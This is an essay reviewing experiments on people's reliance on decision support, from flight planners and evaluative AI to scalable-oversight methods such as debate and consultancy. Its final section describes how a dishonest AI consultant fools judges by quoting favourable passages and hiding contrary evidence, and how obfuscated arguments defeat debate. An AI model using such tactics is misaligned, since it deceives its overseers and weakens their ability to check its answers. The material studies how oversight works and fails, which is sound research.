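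The cases came in a fixed order, which leaves another possible explanation. By the third case, pilots with a search tool had usually seen two good computer routes in a row and may have come to trust the program. This does not make the result unrealistic, because people who use a planner that is usually right would develop the same trust. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of seeing a suggestion from the effect of the program's recent record.

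### The repeat with airline dispatchers

A follow-up report with almost the same title, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, describes an identical experiment with 27 dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground and so routinely re-route aircraft. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) draws on both the dispatchers and the 30 pilots. It concludes that seeing a computer's suggestion early affects how people assess the situation as well as how they compare routes. A poor suggestion can strongly push them towards a poor decision.

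Software is brittle if it works in the situations its designers anticipated and fails in others. According to Smith, software can be brittle because its designers fail to foresee a situation, deliberately simplify the problem to save time or money, misjudge how the program will behave, or make a programming mistake. The usual safeguard is to have a person make the final decision, but the computer's suggestion has already influenced that person, so the safeguard is weaker than it looks.

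The program ran on a Macintosh from around 1990. A modern planner would probably account for uncertainty in the forecast, so it might avoid this particular mistake but make others. The pilots liked the program a good deal, and one said of his colleagues that "You'd have to kill guys to get them off of it." But given what some of them did with the third case, its popularity is poor evidence that they made good decisions with it.

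### Critiquing systems

A person who plans without suggestions can also miss important facts, as the three pilots who never checked the winds did. A critiquing system is meant to catch such mistakes. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, defines it as software that takes a problem and a user's partial or finished solution, and critiques the solution. It can work with limited knowledge, since a program may recognise one kind of mistake without being able to solve the whole problem. The centre considers it well suited to open-ended work where nobody can program in everything relevant, or where people don't want to give up the decision.

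Before a transfusion, technologists in blood laboratories have to identify antibodies in the patient's blood that could attack the donor's cells. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) compared technologists using a program that critiqued their work with others who had no decision support. Over four cases, the group with the program made significantly fewer misdiagnoses (p < 0.000005). They tended to do better even on the one case for which the program's knowledge was inadequate.

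Their explanation resembles the one for the pilots. Because the technologists do the analysis themselves, the computer can check their reasoning for errors, and they have a basis for judging its comments. This is plausible, but an experiment that compares having a critic with having no help cannot show that a critic is better than a computer that does some of the work.

*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020; first published in 1996) compared two roles for the computer in a small study with 32 technologists. In one, the computer completed parts of the analysis whenever the technologist asked. In the other, it monitored the technologist's own analysis and commented on mistakes. Here too, the version that acted only when asked did worse, leading to 29% more errors. That figure is relative and could mean a rise from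 7 errors to 9 or from 100 to 129, so it deserves some caution.

A critic is harder to separate from a planner than these studies suggest. In the pilots' second case, the most useful comment on a southern route would have been that a northern one was eight minutes faster, but the computer would have to find the northern route before it could say so. Such a critic also proposes a plan, but only after the person has made one. The harm that Smith describes comes from suggestions people see early, so a later suggestion might do less harm, though none of these experiments tested that directly.

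Layton and colleagues suggest another compromise, in which the computer could show the best route on each side of the storm, so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose between them. It could also warn about any route that passes too close to a developing storm, or decline to suggest such a route. They caution that pilots might fixate on the routes displayed and overlook a better one, or fail to notice that a suggestion is poor. Evaluative AI, which gives evidence for and against options that the person chooses, is a later response to the same difficulty.

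Alaska Airlines has used a program called Flyways that works partly as a planner and partly as a critic. Aerospace America reports that the program sends alerts while a dispatcher is planning a route. An alert might point out that a small change would bring better winds and save seven minutes. During a six-month trial that began in mid-2020, dispatchers accepted 32% of the suggestions, and the airline then signed a multiyear contract. The dispatchers were clearly not approving everything, but the acceptance rate does not show whether they rejected the right suggestions.

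### The trade-off between finding good plans and noticing bad ones

Drawing their own routes seems to have made pilots less likely to accept a bad suggestion, but it also left some of them with routes that used more fuel when the computer's suggestion was good. Which effect matters more depends on how often the computer is wrong and how much harm a bad plan does.

The following rough estimate is based on the choices of only 20 pilots. Suppose the computer's suggestion is as good as in the second case on 99 of 100 flights, and as bad as in the third case on the other one. On each of the 99 flights, drawing by hand would use an average of 1.2% more fuel, because four pilots in ten would use 3% more. The total would be about 1.2 flights' worth of fuel. On the remaining flight, drawing by hand would reduce the chance of taking the bad route from 40% to 10%.

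The two versions therefore break even if taking the bad route does as much harm as wasting the fuel for about four flights (1.2 ÷ 0.3). If ten suggestions in 100 were bad, the break-even point would fall to about a third of one flight's fuel. Flying between two severe storms could injure people or damage the aircraft, but many such flights would be unharmed, so it is hard to say whether the average harm would be more or less than four flights' fuel. The calculation also leaves out the extra fuel that the drawing pilots used in the third case. Including it would make drawing look worse.

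The case for letting the computer propose a plan is stronger when it plans more reliably, but people may then be less prepared for when it fails. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) warns that an AI that completes an entire function, from gathering data to acting, will leave people most out of the loop and most likely to suffer when it is wrong. The flight planner did much less, since the pilots could still see the weather and made every decision.

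The pilots could also understand every route. They knew how thunderstorms behave, and the information they needed to reject the eastern route was on their screens. Two of those who chose it said afterwards that the western route was better. Their problem was attention and automation bias, so a display that made them compare the routes more carefully might have fixed it. A grid operator who studies a dozen-step switching plan just as carefully may still be unable to tell whether it is sound.

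Drawing and critiquing also both require the operator to have a plan for the computer to assess. The pilots could always produce one, even if it was wasteful. A grid operator with six minutes may not find any switching sequence that clears the overload. They could still propose paying power stations to change their output, and ask the computer to check that this would work. They would understand the plan they approved, but would lose the savings that were the reason for using the AI planner.

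## Experiments on support that gives evidence for the user's own hypotheses

An operator who cannot work out a whole plan may still be able to name a few possibilities worth examining. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed building decision support around that ability. In evaluative AI, also called hypothesis-driven support, the person chooses which hypotheses to examine, and the computer gives evidence for and against each. In the more common recommendation-driven support, the computer proposes an answer, often with reasons, and the person accepts or rejects it.

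Miller compares the two kinds of support to friends with equally good judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you have in mind and points out its strengths and weaknesses. When Miller put the choice to an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster. Prudence's popularity, like the pilots' liking for the flight planner, is weak evidence of good decisions.

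Miller's main argument is that someone who receives a recommendation has to judge both the problem itself (does this patient have cancer?) and the computer's reasoning (is this advice sound?). Explanations of a recommendation mostly help with the second. Miller wants computers to help with the first by supporting the way experts already work. According to the research Miller draws on, experts use intuition to narrow the options to a few, then look for evidence on each. In a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. Trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions.

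Miller intends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where people have time to explore. That excludes the grid operator with six minutes, but not the engineers who plan for such an overload. Miller also concedes that people may ignore the evidence, as they often ignore explanations, and that weighing it will probably take more effort than reading a recommendation.

### One diagnosis handled both ways

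Suppose a doctor is examining a mark on a patient's back. A recommendation-driven program displays "basal cell carcinoma", a common skin cancer, and lists its reasons: the location, the colour, some scarring and occasional bleeding. The doctor can agree or disagree, but a doctor who suspects melanoma gets little help in testing that suspicion.

Miller's prototype lists seven possible diagnoses and highlights the three most likely, but never picks one. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the program shows four points in its favour and three against it: the mark is asymmetric, it itches, and its colour changed recently. The doctor can then select melanoma and see the evidence on that. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for photographs of skin lesions.

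An oracle, which only answers questions, can answer "What is this mark?" with a diagnosis, whereas an evaluative AI answers only questions about diagnoses the doctor has chosen to examine. But the program's highlighted shortlist is still advice, and it steers the doctor away from the right diagnosis if that is one of the other four.

The method's output can also become overwhelming when there are many options and features to consider, as Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues warn in *An approach to Evaluative AI through Large Language Models*. Their system used a language model to present the evidence in conversation. Of the 50 people who tried it, 88% classified a document correctly, but everyone saw the same document and there was no comparison group.

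### How to score a piece of evidence

A program needs a way to decide whether a fact counts for or against a hypothesis, and how strongly. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used a measure called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a fact x, it is

woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

The fraction compares how often the fact occurs when the hypothesis is true with how often it occurs when the hypothesis is false. A positive score means the fact supports the hypothesis, a negative score means the fact counts against it, and zero means the fact is uninformative. By Bayes' rule, the score is how much the fact changes the log-odds of the hypothesis.

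In an invented example, 60% of basal cell carcinomas bleed, compared with 20% of other marks. Bleeding then has a weight of ln(0.6 / 0.2) = ln 3, about 1.10. If 20% of the carcinomas itch, compared with 40% of other marks, itching has a weight of ln 0.5, about −0.69. For a mark that both bleeds and itches, the weights add up to 0.41, which multiplies the odds of carcinoma by 1.5. A doctor who started with a 20% chance of carcinoma should now put it at about 27%.

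Adding the scores like this assumes that the facts are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true. If bleeding and scarring usually occur together, the program counts nearly the same evidence twice. Le and colleagues also suggest letting people adjust the weights. A doctor who sees that dense hair in the photograph has affected a score could set that score's weight to zero.

### Better decisions about house prices

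Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age, its location and the quality of its construction. One group also saw the computer's prediction and the evidence for and against it. A second group saw the same evidence but not the prediction. The third group saw the evidence for and against each of the three price bands, but no prediction.

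Participants estimated the probability of each price band, and the researchers scored these estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the actual outcome (lower is better). The group with evidence on all three bands averaged 0.267, compared with 0.290 for the recommendation group and 0.295 for the group that saw evidence without the prediction. Both differences were statistically significant, and the three groups took about the same time.

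When the computer was wrong, the recommendation group agreed with it 74% of the time, and the group that saw evidence on every band agreed 53% of the time. When the computer was right, the recommendation group went against it 18% of the time and the evidence group 24%. Evaluative AI reduced overreliance, but people also missed more good advice.

That trade was a good one here because the researchers chose houses so that the computer would be wrong on half of them. With a more accurate computer, it could easily be a bad one. If people reacted to right and wrong predictions at the same rates as in this experiment, and everyone who disagreed with a wrong prediction picked the correct band, the recommendation group would do better overall once the computer was right more than about 76% of the time. The true break-even point is probably lower, because some people who rejected a wrong prediction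 will have picked the other wrong band.

The scores were also poor in absolute terms. By Le and colleagues' formula, someone who guessed at random and gave each guess a one-third chance of being right would average about 0.22, better than any of the three groups. People were too confident, and the evidence was often misleading. For one house, all the evidence for "medium" was positive and the evidence against "high" was strong. In a smaller follow-up with 95 people, everyone in the evidence group chose "medium", but the house had sold for a high price. Removing the recommendation does not protect people from a faulty model, because the same model produces the evidence.

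### No improvement on income estimates

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested the idea on 375 people in Germany. Participants read 20 facts about each of four people, such as their age, education and number of children, and estimated the chance that each person earned more than the median income. Accurate estimates earned a bonus of up to £6. Answering 50% every time would give a Brier score of 0.25.

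| Help given | Participants | Mean Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation alone | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence always displayed | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| None | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The last group is the closest to Miller's proposal, because participants chose whether to see the evidence for and against a high income. It had the worst average, but the overall difference among the five groups was not significant (p = 0.154). Each person made only four estimates, so luck affected the scores considerably. The experiment neither supports the claim that evaluative AI improves decisions nor shows that evidence on request makes them worse.

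Only 57 of the 91 people in that group opened both kinds of evidence every time. People in the group also seem to have thought less about the facts themselves. When asked afterwards how they had decided, they mentioned an average of 1.6 of the listed characteristics, compared with 3.1 for people without help. Kornowicz suspects that people relied on the computer for some of the thinking, which evaluative AI is supposed to prevent.

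### Signal detection theory

Two people can make about the same number of mistakes but of different kinds. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separately measures how well people can tell two kinds of case apart and how much evidence they require before saying "yes".

The theory assumes that each case gives a person an impression of some strength. Impressions vary, but they tend to be stronger when the answer really is "yes". The person says "yes" whenever the impression is stronger than some threshold. Let H be the hit rate, the share of true cases that get a "yes", and F the false-alarm rate, the share of false cases that get one. Sensitivity, d′, and the threshold, c, are

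d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so Z(0.5) is 0, Z(0.84) is about 0.99 and Z(0.16) is about −0.99. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling true cases from false ones. A positive c means the person is reluctant to say "yes", and a negative c means they say it readily.

Suppose two reviewers judge whether plans are sound. The first accepts 84% of the good plans and 16% of the bad ones. The second accepts 93% of the good plans and 31% of the bad ones.

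| Reviewer | Z(H) | Z(F) | Sensitivity d′ | Threshold c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts 84% of good plans, 16% of bad | 0.99 | −0.99 | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| Accepts 93% of good plans, 31% of bad | 1.48 | −0.50 | 1.97 | −0.49 |

The reviewers are almost equally good at telling good plans from bad ones, but the second requires less evidence to accept a plan. If each reviewed 950 good plans and 50 bad ones, the first would accept 8 bad plans and the second 15 or 16, but the second would refuse about 86 fewer good plans. The second reviewer is the better choice only if accepting a bad plan does less than about 11 times as much harm as refusing a good one. With the costs used earlier, €5 million for a failed plan and €200,000 for a refusal, the stricter reviewer is clearly better.

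### Recommendations lower the evidence people require

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used this theory to look for effects that accuracy scores would not show. In their experiment, 290 members of the UK public saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. The puzzles contained red herrings, words that seem to belong together but don't. Each person did ten puzzles with feedback and ten without. The AI help consisted of GPT-4 outputs that the researchers had selected to be right 70% of the time.

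The researchers assigned people at random to five groups:

- no AI help;
- a yes-or-no recommendation;
- a recommendation with an explanation and a sign of how uncertain it was;
- a recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations;
- the evidence and its uncertainty, with no recommendation.

Neither overall accuracy, measured by the Brier score, nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation of any kind required less evidence before saying that a theme was present. Compared with the group that had no help, their threshold was significantly lower, by 0.19 with a plain recommendation, 0.34 with an explained one, and 0.21 with a recommendation and tools for exploring alternatives. With evidence alone, the threshold was 0.09 lower, which was not a significant difference.

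The explained recommendation had the largest effect, although explanations are supposed to help people question a computer's advice. Letting people explore alternatives did not remove the effect either. This matters for designers who might keep the recommendation and add an evaluative display beside it.

People who received a recommendation, with or without an explanation, also lowered their thresholds further between the first ten puzzles and the last ten. Benk and Miller found no such change in people who received no help or only evidence. A company that checked its reviewers' standards only in their first week could therefore miss a later decline, although ten puzzles are too few to show how far standards would fall.

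The baseline threshold in the statistical model was 1.16, so people without help were very reluctant to say that a theme was present. If a person's sensitivity were 1, that threshold would give a hit rate of about 25% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The downward shift of 0.34 would raise these rates to 37% and 9%. In a criminal investigation, where "yes" identifies a suspect, nearly twice as many innocent people would come under suspicion.

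Benk and Miller call this a "hidden bias", but the lower threshold wasn't obviously worse. If a theme was present in about half the puzzles and both kinds of mistake mattered equally, the best threshold would be zero. People without help had a threshold far above zero, and recommendations moved it closer. The shift could also be a reasonable response to the advice. If the AI recommended "yes" more often than people said it on their own, anyone who gave the advice some weight would say "yes" more often too. The experiment shows that a recommendation can change people's threshold without changing their accuracy, but whether the new threshold is worse depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

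The result for evidence alone is also uncertain. The estimated shift was −0.09 with a standard error of 0.06, so the true value could plausibly be anything from about −0.21 to +0.03, a range that includes the shift for a plain recommendation. Participants with evidence alone took longest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 for a plain recommendation, but their sensitivity improved most between the two halves of the experiment.

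### Whether expertise protects people

Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible to this shift as novices. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but they did not require more or less evidence. However, these experts were members of the public who happened to know more, not professionals whose job is to make such judgements. The result also shows that knowledge doesn't predict the threshold in general, which is slightly different from showing that recommendations shift everyone's threshold equally.

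Training seems to affect how readily people follow advice. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 members of the public on judging, with advice from an AI, whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Across the experiment, when the AI was wrong, members of the public made the same mistake 74% of the time and tutors 66%. But tutors also rejected more of its correct advice, and averaged 71% right overall, compared with 75% for the public and 80% for the AI alone.

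Without help, the tutors were no better than the public, so they had little reason to overrule the AI as often as they did. A more skilled group might have gained from overruling it that often. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the effects of AI explanations in diagnosing skin disease also varied with the user's expertise. Expertise probably protects people from some bad advice, but it may not protect them from a gradual change in their standards.

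### Making people think before they see the answer

Designers can also keep the recommendation but delay it. Cognitive forcing interrupts quick, intuitive judgements so that people think a decision through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the method to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose.

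Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an experiment with 199 people to test three ways of delaying an AI's suggestions. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal and had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one version, people had to click to see its suggestion. In another, they answered before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or had no AI at all.

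In cases where the AI was wrong, people working without it picked the right ingredient 49% of the time. The figure was 27% with cognitive forcing and 8% when people immediately saw the AI's suggestion and explanation. Cognitive forcing therefore prevented less than half of the drop in accuracy caused by wrong advice.

Forcing brought no overall gain. People with AI support picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it, compared with 42% for people working alone. Those in the forcing group must therefore have used the AI less when it was right. By a rough calculation from these averages, they chose correctly for 67% of those meals, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately.

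The version with a button tested the restriction on initiative on a small scale, since the AI gave its answer only when asked. Its results did not differ significantly from those of the other two forcing designs. This is more encouraging for the question-only proposal than the flight-planning study, where having to ask for a route gave pilots little protection. But people who clicked the button still got a complete answer to accept or reject. Miller objects that cognitive forcing amounts to Bluster pausing before giving an opinion, because the person gets help only with the computer's option.

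The designs that reduced overreliance most were also the ones people liked and trusted least, so few staff may choose them if employers let them pick their own software. When the AI was wrong, the designs significantly increased the number of fully correct choices among people who enjoy effortful thinking, but the improvement among those who enjoy it less was too small to be significant.

### Whether people look at the evidence

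Evaluative AI cannot work if people don't read the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess claims, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each of eight claims, an AI gave a verdict and a figure for its certainty, and participants could open two documents it had used. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

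Participants opened the source documents more often than earlier studies would suggest, in which 10% to 28% of people followed links to an AI's sources. In this experiment, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. The documents were on the same screen and opened with a click, which probably explains much of the difference. A written explanation made people less thorough. Without one, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one.

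People used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. In the earlier calculation of what an approval adds, the odds that an approved plan is bad depended on the ratio of the second rate to the first. Here that ratio is 0.49, close to the 0.44 of the made-up competent reviewer. Ordinary people with evidence in front of them can evidently add something by approving or refusing an answer.

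Everyone saw the AI's verdict, so this experiment does not directly test evaluative AI. It also had no group without the documents, so it cannot show how much they helped. And "do more research" was an easy choice, since nobody had to do the research.

### Why the results conflict

In both Le's and Kornowicz's experiments, people who saw evidence on every option did better than people who saw a recommendation together with evidence, although the two studies appear to disagree. The difference was 0.023 in Le's experiment and 0.016 in Kornowicz's, where it could easily be due to chance. Kornowicz's disappointing result came from a group that Le's experiment did not include, in which people saw evidence only if they asked for it. Letting people choose whether to see evidence, which Miller regards as essential, may therefore be part of the problem, at least for people who don't much care about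 the decision.

The quality of the computer's advice also differed. Le and colleagues used a model that was wrong on half the houses, which favored any design that made people rely less on the model. Kornowicz's model was right about 75% of the time, but its Brier score of 0.178 was only a little better than the 0.200 of people without help, and 44% of those people beat it, so any kind of support could add little. Le and colleagues had no group without help, so their experiment cannot show whether evaluative AI was better than no help.

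Incentives probably explain less. Le and colleagues paid a £2 bonus for getting at least nine of the 12 houses right. Kornowicz offered up to £6 for only four estimates, to imitate a decision with higher stakes, yet many participants still did not open the evidence. Perhaps that is too little to imitate the stakes of a medical diagnosis. Kornowicz's participants also got no feedback until they had finished, so they could not learn whether the evidence was worth reading.

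The task can change which kind of help works best, even if the AI's accuracy stays the same. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), people used an AI that was right on six problems in ten. On visual puzzles, they scored 25% without the AI and between 54% and 61% with it, and adding explanations or probabilities to its answer made no significant difference. On logic questions from a law school admission test, people scored 49% with only the AI's answer and 73% when a language model also explained it.

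A likely reason is that people can check a verbal argument step by step, but an explanation of a visual pattern may sound convincing whether or not it fits. Even on the logic questions, people corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes. In a smaller experiment with the visual puzzles, explanations made people more confident but no more accurate.

Evaluative AI can make people do more of the work, but it may not keep them from finding out the computer's prediction. When there are only two options, evidence against one is evidence for the other, so an evaluative display comes close to a recommendation. With more options, people can still sometimes work out the prediction. In Le's experiment, participants could have added up the weights for each price band, and the highest total would have been the prediction that the researchers had hidden.

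### An AI far better than its user

In some of these experiments, the AI was much more accurate than people working alone (75% to 42% on the meals, and 60% to 25% on the visual puzzles). But it was still wrong often enough for people to gain by overruling it, and an ordinary person could attempt most of the tasks. None of the experiments tested an AI that is rarely wrong on problems its user can neither solve nor judge.

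With such an AI, the results could reverse. People in Le's experiment who saw evidence on every price band agreed with the computer on 76% of the houses it got right. If people did the same with an AI that was right 99% of the time, they would get about 75% of their answers right, but they would get 99% right if they accepted all of the AI's answers. They would probably learn to agree with it more often, but then they would be following its evidence much as other people follow a recommendation.

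As with a critiquing system, the person also has to supply the options to assess, and a grid operator is unlikely to think of the best switching plan. The AI could add it, as the GridOptions tool does by presenting several options for comparison. Evidence for and against each option could then help an operator who cares about something the AI was not told, such as the hospital's second supply. But if people can easily tell which option the AI rates highest, Benk and Miller's results suggest that they will require less evidence before accepting it.

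The operator would also have to judge the evidence. People in Le's follow-up could not tell that the evidence on one house was misleading, even though the subject was familiar and there were only six facts to consider. An operator would have less chance of noticing misleading evidence about how dozens of automatic controllers interact. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, propose having several models, built from different sources and styles of reasoning, deliberate over the hypotheses and the evidence. This could expose a mistake that only one model makes, but it would not help if they all make the same one. The paper is a research agenda and does not test whether people would judge better with this approach.

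## Experiments on helping people judge answers beyond their expertise

Research on scalable oversight, unlike the experiments on evaluative AI, studies judges who cannot work out the answer alone. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. In the paper's early test, people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant or the people on their own.

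In these experiments, someone has to know the right answer in order to score the judge, but the judge must not be able to find it. Researchers usually arrange this by hiding a text. The judge gets a question about a science-fiction story and two possible answers, and sees only the passages that the AI chooses to quote. Other experiments use subjects that the AI knows better than the judge, such as university-level science. Hiding a text gives a cleaner test, but it is a milder handicap than the grid operator's, because someone who hasn't read a story can still follow an argument about it.

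### How debate shrinks a dispute

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. Two AI systems defend opposite answers, and a judge picks the winner, which earns a reward. Debate should favour the truth if lies are harder to defend than to expose. In the original proposal, the debaters narrow their disagreement to something small enough for the judge to check, so the judge does not have to weigh the whole argument.

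Suppose an AI, the claimant, says that a list of 1,024 numbers adds up to 50,000. The true total is 49,990, and a second AI, the challenger, disputes the claim.

1. The claimant gives a total for each half of the list, say 25,100 for the first 512 numbers and 24,900 for the last 512. The judge checks that these add up to 50,000.
2. The challenger picks the half it thinks is wrong. The last 512 numbers really add up to 24,890, so it picks those.
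3. The claimant splits that half into two groups of 256 and gives a total for each. The challenger picks again, and so on.
4. After ten rounds, they are arguing about one number. The claimant says that the 771st number on the list is 57. The judge looks and finds 47.

The claimant can choose where to hide the error of 10 but cannot get rid of it, because two correct halves never add up to a wrong total. The judge does ten additions and looks up one number, instead of doing 1,023 additions. A list of a million numbers would take only twice as many rounds.

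*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work for software. One AI writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a particular function gives the wrong result. The two AIs trace their disagreement to a library the function uses, and finally to which version of it is installed. A person can look up the version without understanding the program.

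A debate about the dozen-step switching plan might narrow to whether the voltage at one substation is too high after step seven, which the operator could test in a simulator. If the challenger can raise objections without being asked, debate would help operators who do not know what to ask, because the challenger has a reason to point out the drawback.

Debate can fail if the judge gets the last step wrong, or if the record the judge consults is wrong. It also fails if both AI systems make the same mistake, since neither will object to it. The challenger also has to know, in every round, which part of the claim is false.

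### Flaws that neither side can find

Suppose the claimant says that a number several hundred digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both AI systems can run a quick test and learn that the claim is false, but the test does not reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast general method for finding them. The claimant divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and says that no range contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten statements is false. If the challenger picks a range at random, it will be wrong nine times out of ten, so the claimant will probably win.

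Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments also arose without prompting in earlier experiments on debate. Their protocol, prover-estimator debate, no longer requires the challenger to locate the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. The prover then picks a part and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that part. The prover gains only if it named the right direction, and its reward depends on how far off the estimate was. People judge the last small claim directly.

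In the prime-number example, the estimator can say that exactly one statement is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. The prover can pick a statement and say that 90% is too low. The prover will probably be right, but its reward is small because the estimate was off by only 0.1. If it does the same within that range, the next error is at most 0.01. The estimator therefore doesn't need to find a factor to avoid losing to a false claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do this in general with an amount of computation comparable to the prover's.

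The protocol also rejects some sound arguments, because it requires them to be stable. Suppose each part of an argument has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the chance that this changes the conclusion is at most

ρ × ε

If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, reversing the majority means overturning a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. But if an argument consists of twelve claims that must all be true, ρ is 12. A switching plan that one bad step would ruin is this kind of argument. The protocol greatly reduces the work of checking only when ρ is much smaller than the number of parts, so it may not help the grid operator much.

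The prover loses if it can find only unstable arguments for a true claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail. That is reasonable for training an AI, but less so for an operator whose line stays overloaded after a refusal. Their result is a theorem, not an experiment, and they published a corrected version in July 2026 after finding an error in their definition of stability.

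### Consultancy: questioning one AI that may be wrong

An operator who questions a single AI has no challenger to help. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this arrangement, called consultancy, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The experimenters assign one expert an answer to defend, and half the time it is wrong. A judge questions the expert and then decides whether to believe the answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person's dialogue with a language model has the same structure, which makes consultancy the closest laboratory test of an operator questioning an AI they cannot check.

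Michael and colleagues used stories of about 28,000 characters. The experts were mostly members of a university debating team, and GPT-4 took their place in some sessions. The experts could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), with GPT-4 Turbo as the expert and both people and AI systems as judges. The models are now old, but these remain the standard results. The table shows how often judges picked the correct answer from two options.

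| Study | Expert | Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael and colleagues | Person | Person | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Person | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People in Khan's experiment did much better after questioning an AI that was wrong half the time than with no help, so operators may benefit from questioning even an unreliable AI. Debate helped more than questioning, except in the sessions with GPT-4, which argued poorly. In those sessions, judges were right more often when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer (87%) than the right one (74%), apparently because its lies were easy to spot.

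Skilled human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. If right and wrong consultants were equally common, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges accepted about 88% of right answers. Dividing the first rate by the second gives about 0.45, almost the same as for the hypothetical competent reviewer at the start. The lower this ratio, the more an approval should raise confidence in an answer. If an AI were rarely wrong, judges would probably be less suspicious and accept more of its mistakes.

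The judges were also overconfident. Michael and colleagues scored them by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Someone who said "50%" and stopped immediately would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 after debates between people but −1.24 after consultancy with a person, which is worse than if they had answered "50%" without consulting anyone. The penalty for extra rounds explains only about 0.2 of the 1.24 points lost after consultancy. The scoring rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and a judge who gave the right answer only a 5% chance would lose 4.3 points.

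### Why questions fail to bring out the evidence

In consultancies between people, 52% of the judges' mistakes involved failing to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In Khan's experiment the figure was 74%. A consultant with the wrong answer could quote passages that seemed to support it and leave out those that disproved it. Khan and colleagues explain that this is hard to detect because a judge who sees no contrary evidence cannot tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it.

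An honest AI could also leave out key evidence, such as a plan's effect on the voltage, if nobody had told it that this mattered. In debates, mistakes most often happened because the debater with the right answer chose its quotations badly. Better debaters should reduce this problem.

Khan and colleagues tested this with AI judges by making the experts more persuasive. They generated up to 32 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. If this also holds for human judges, questioning a single AI will become less reliable as AI systems get better at arguing.

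The marked quotations probably explain much of the improvement. AI judges became less accurate when the experts could not quote, and more accurate when they could only quote. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without checked quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. In a control room, simulator results could serve the same purpose if the simulator is accurate and someone runs the right test.

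With two debaters, people who could ask questions were exactly as accurate as people who only read the transcript. The transcripts were limited to 900 words, which take about four minutes to read at an ordinary pace. A grid operator with six minutes could read one, but would have only two minutes left to run a test and decide.

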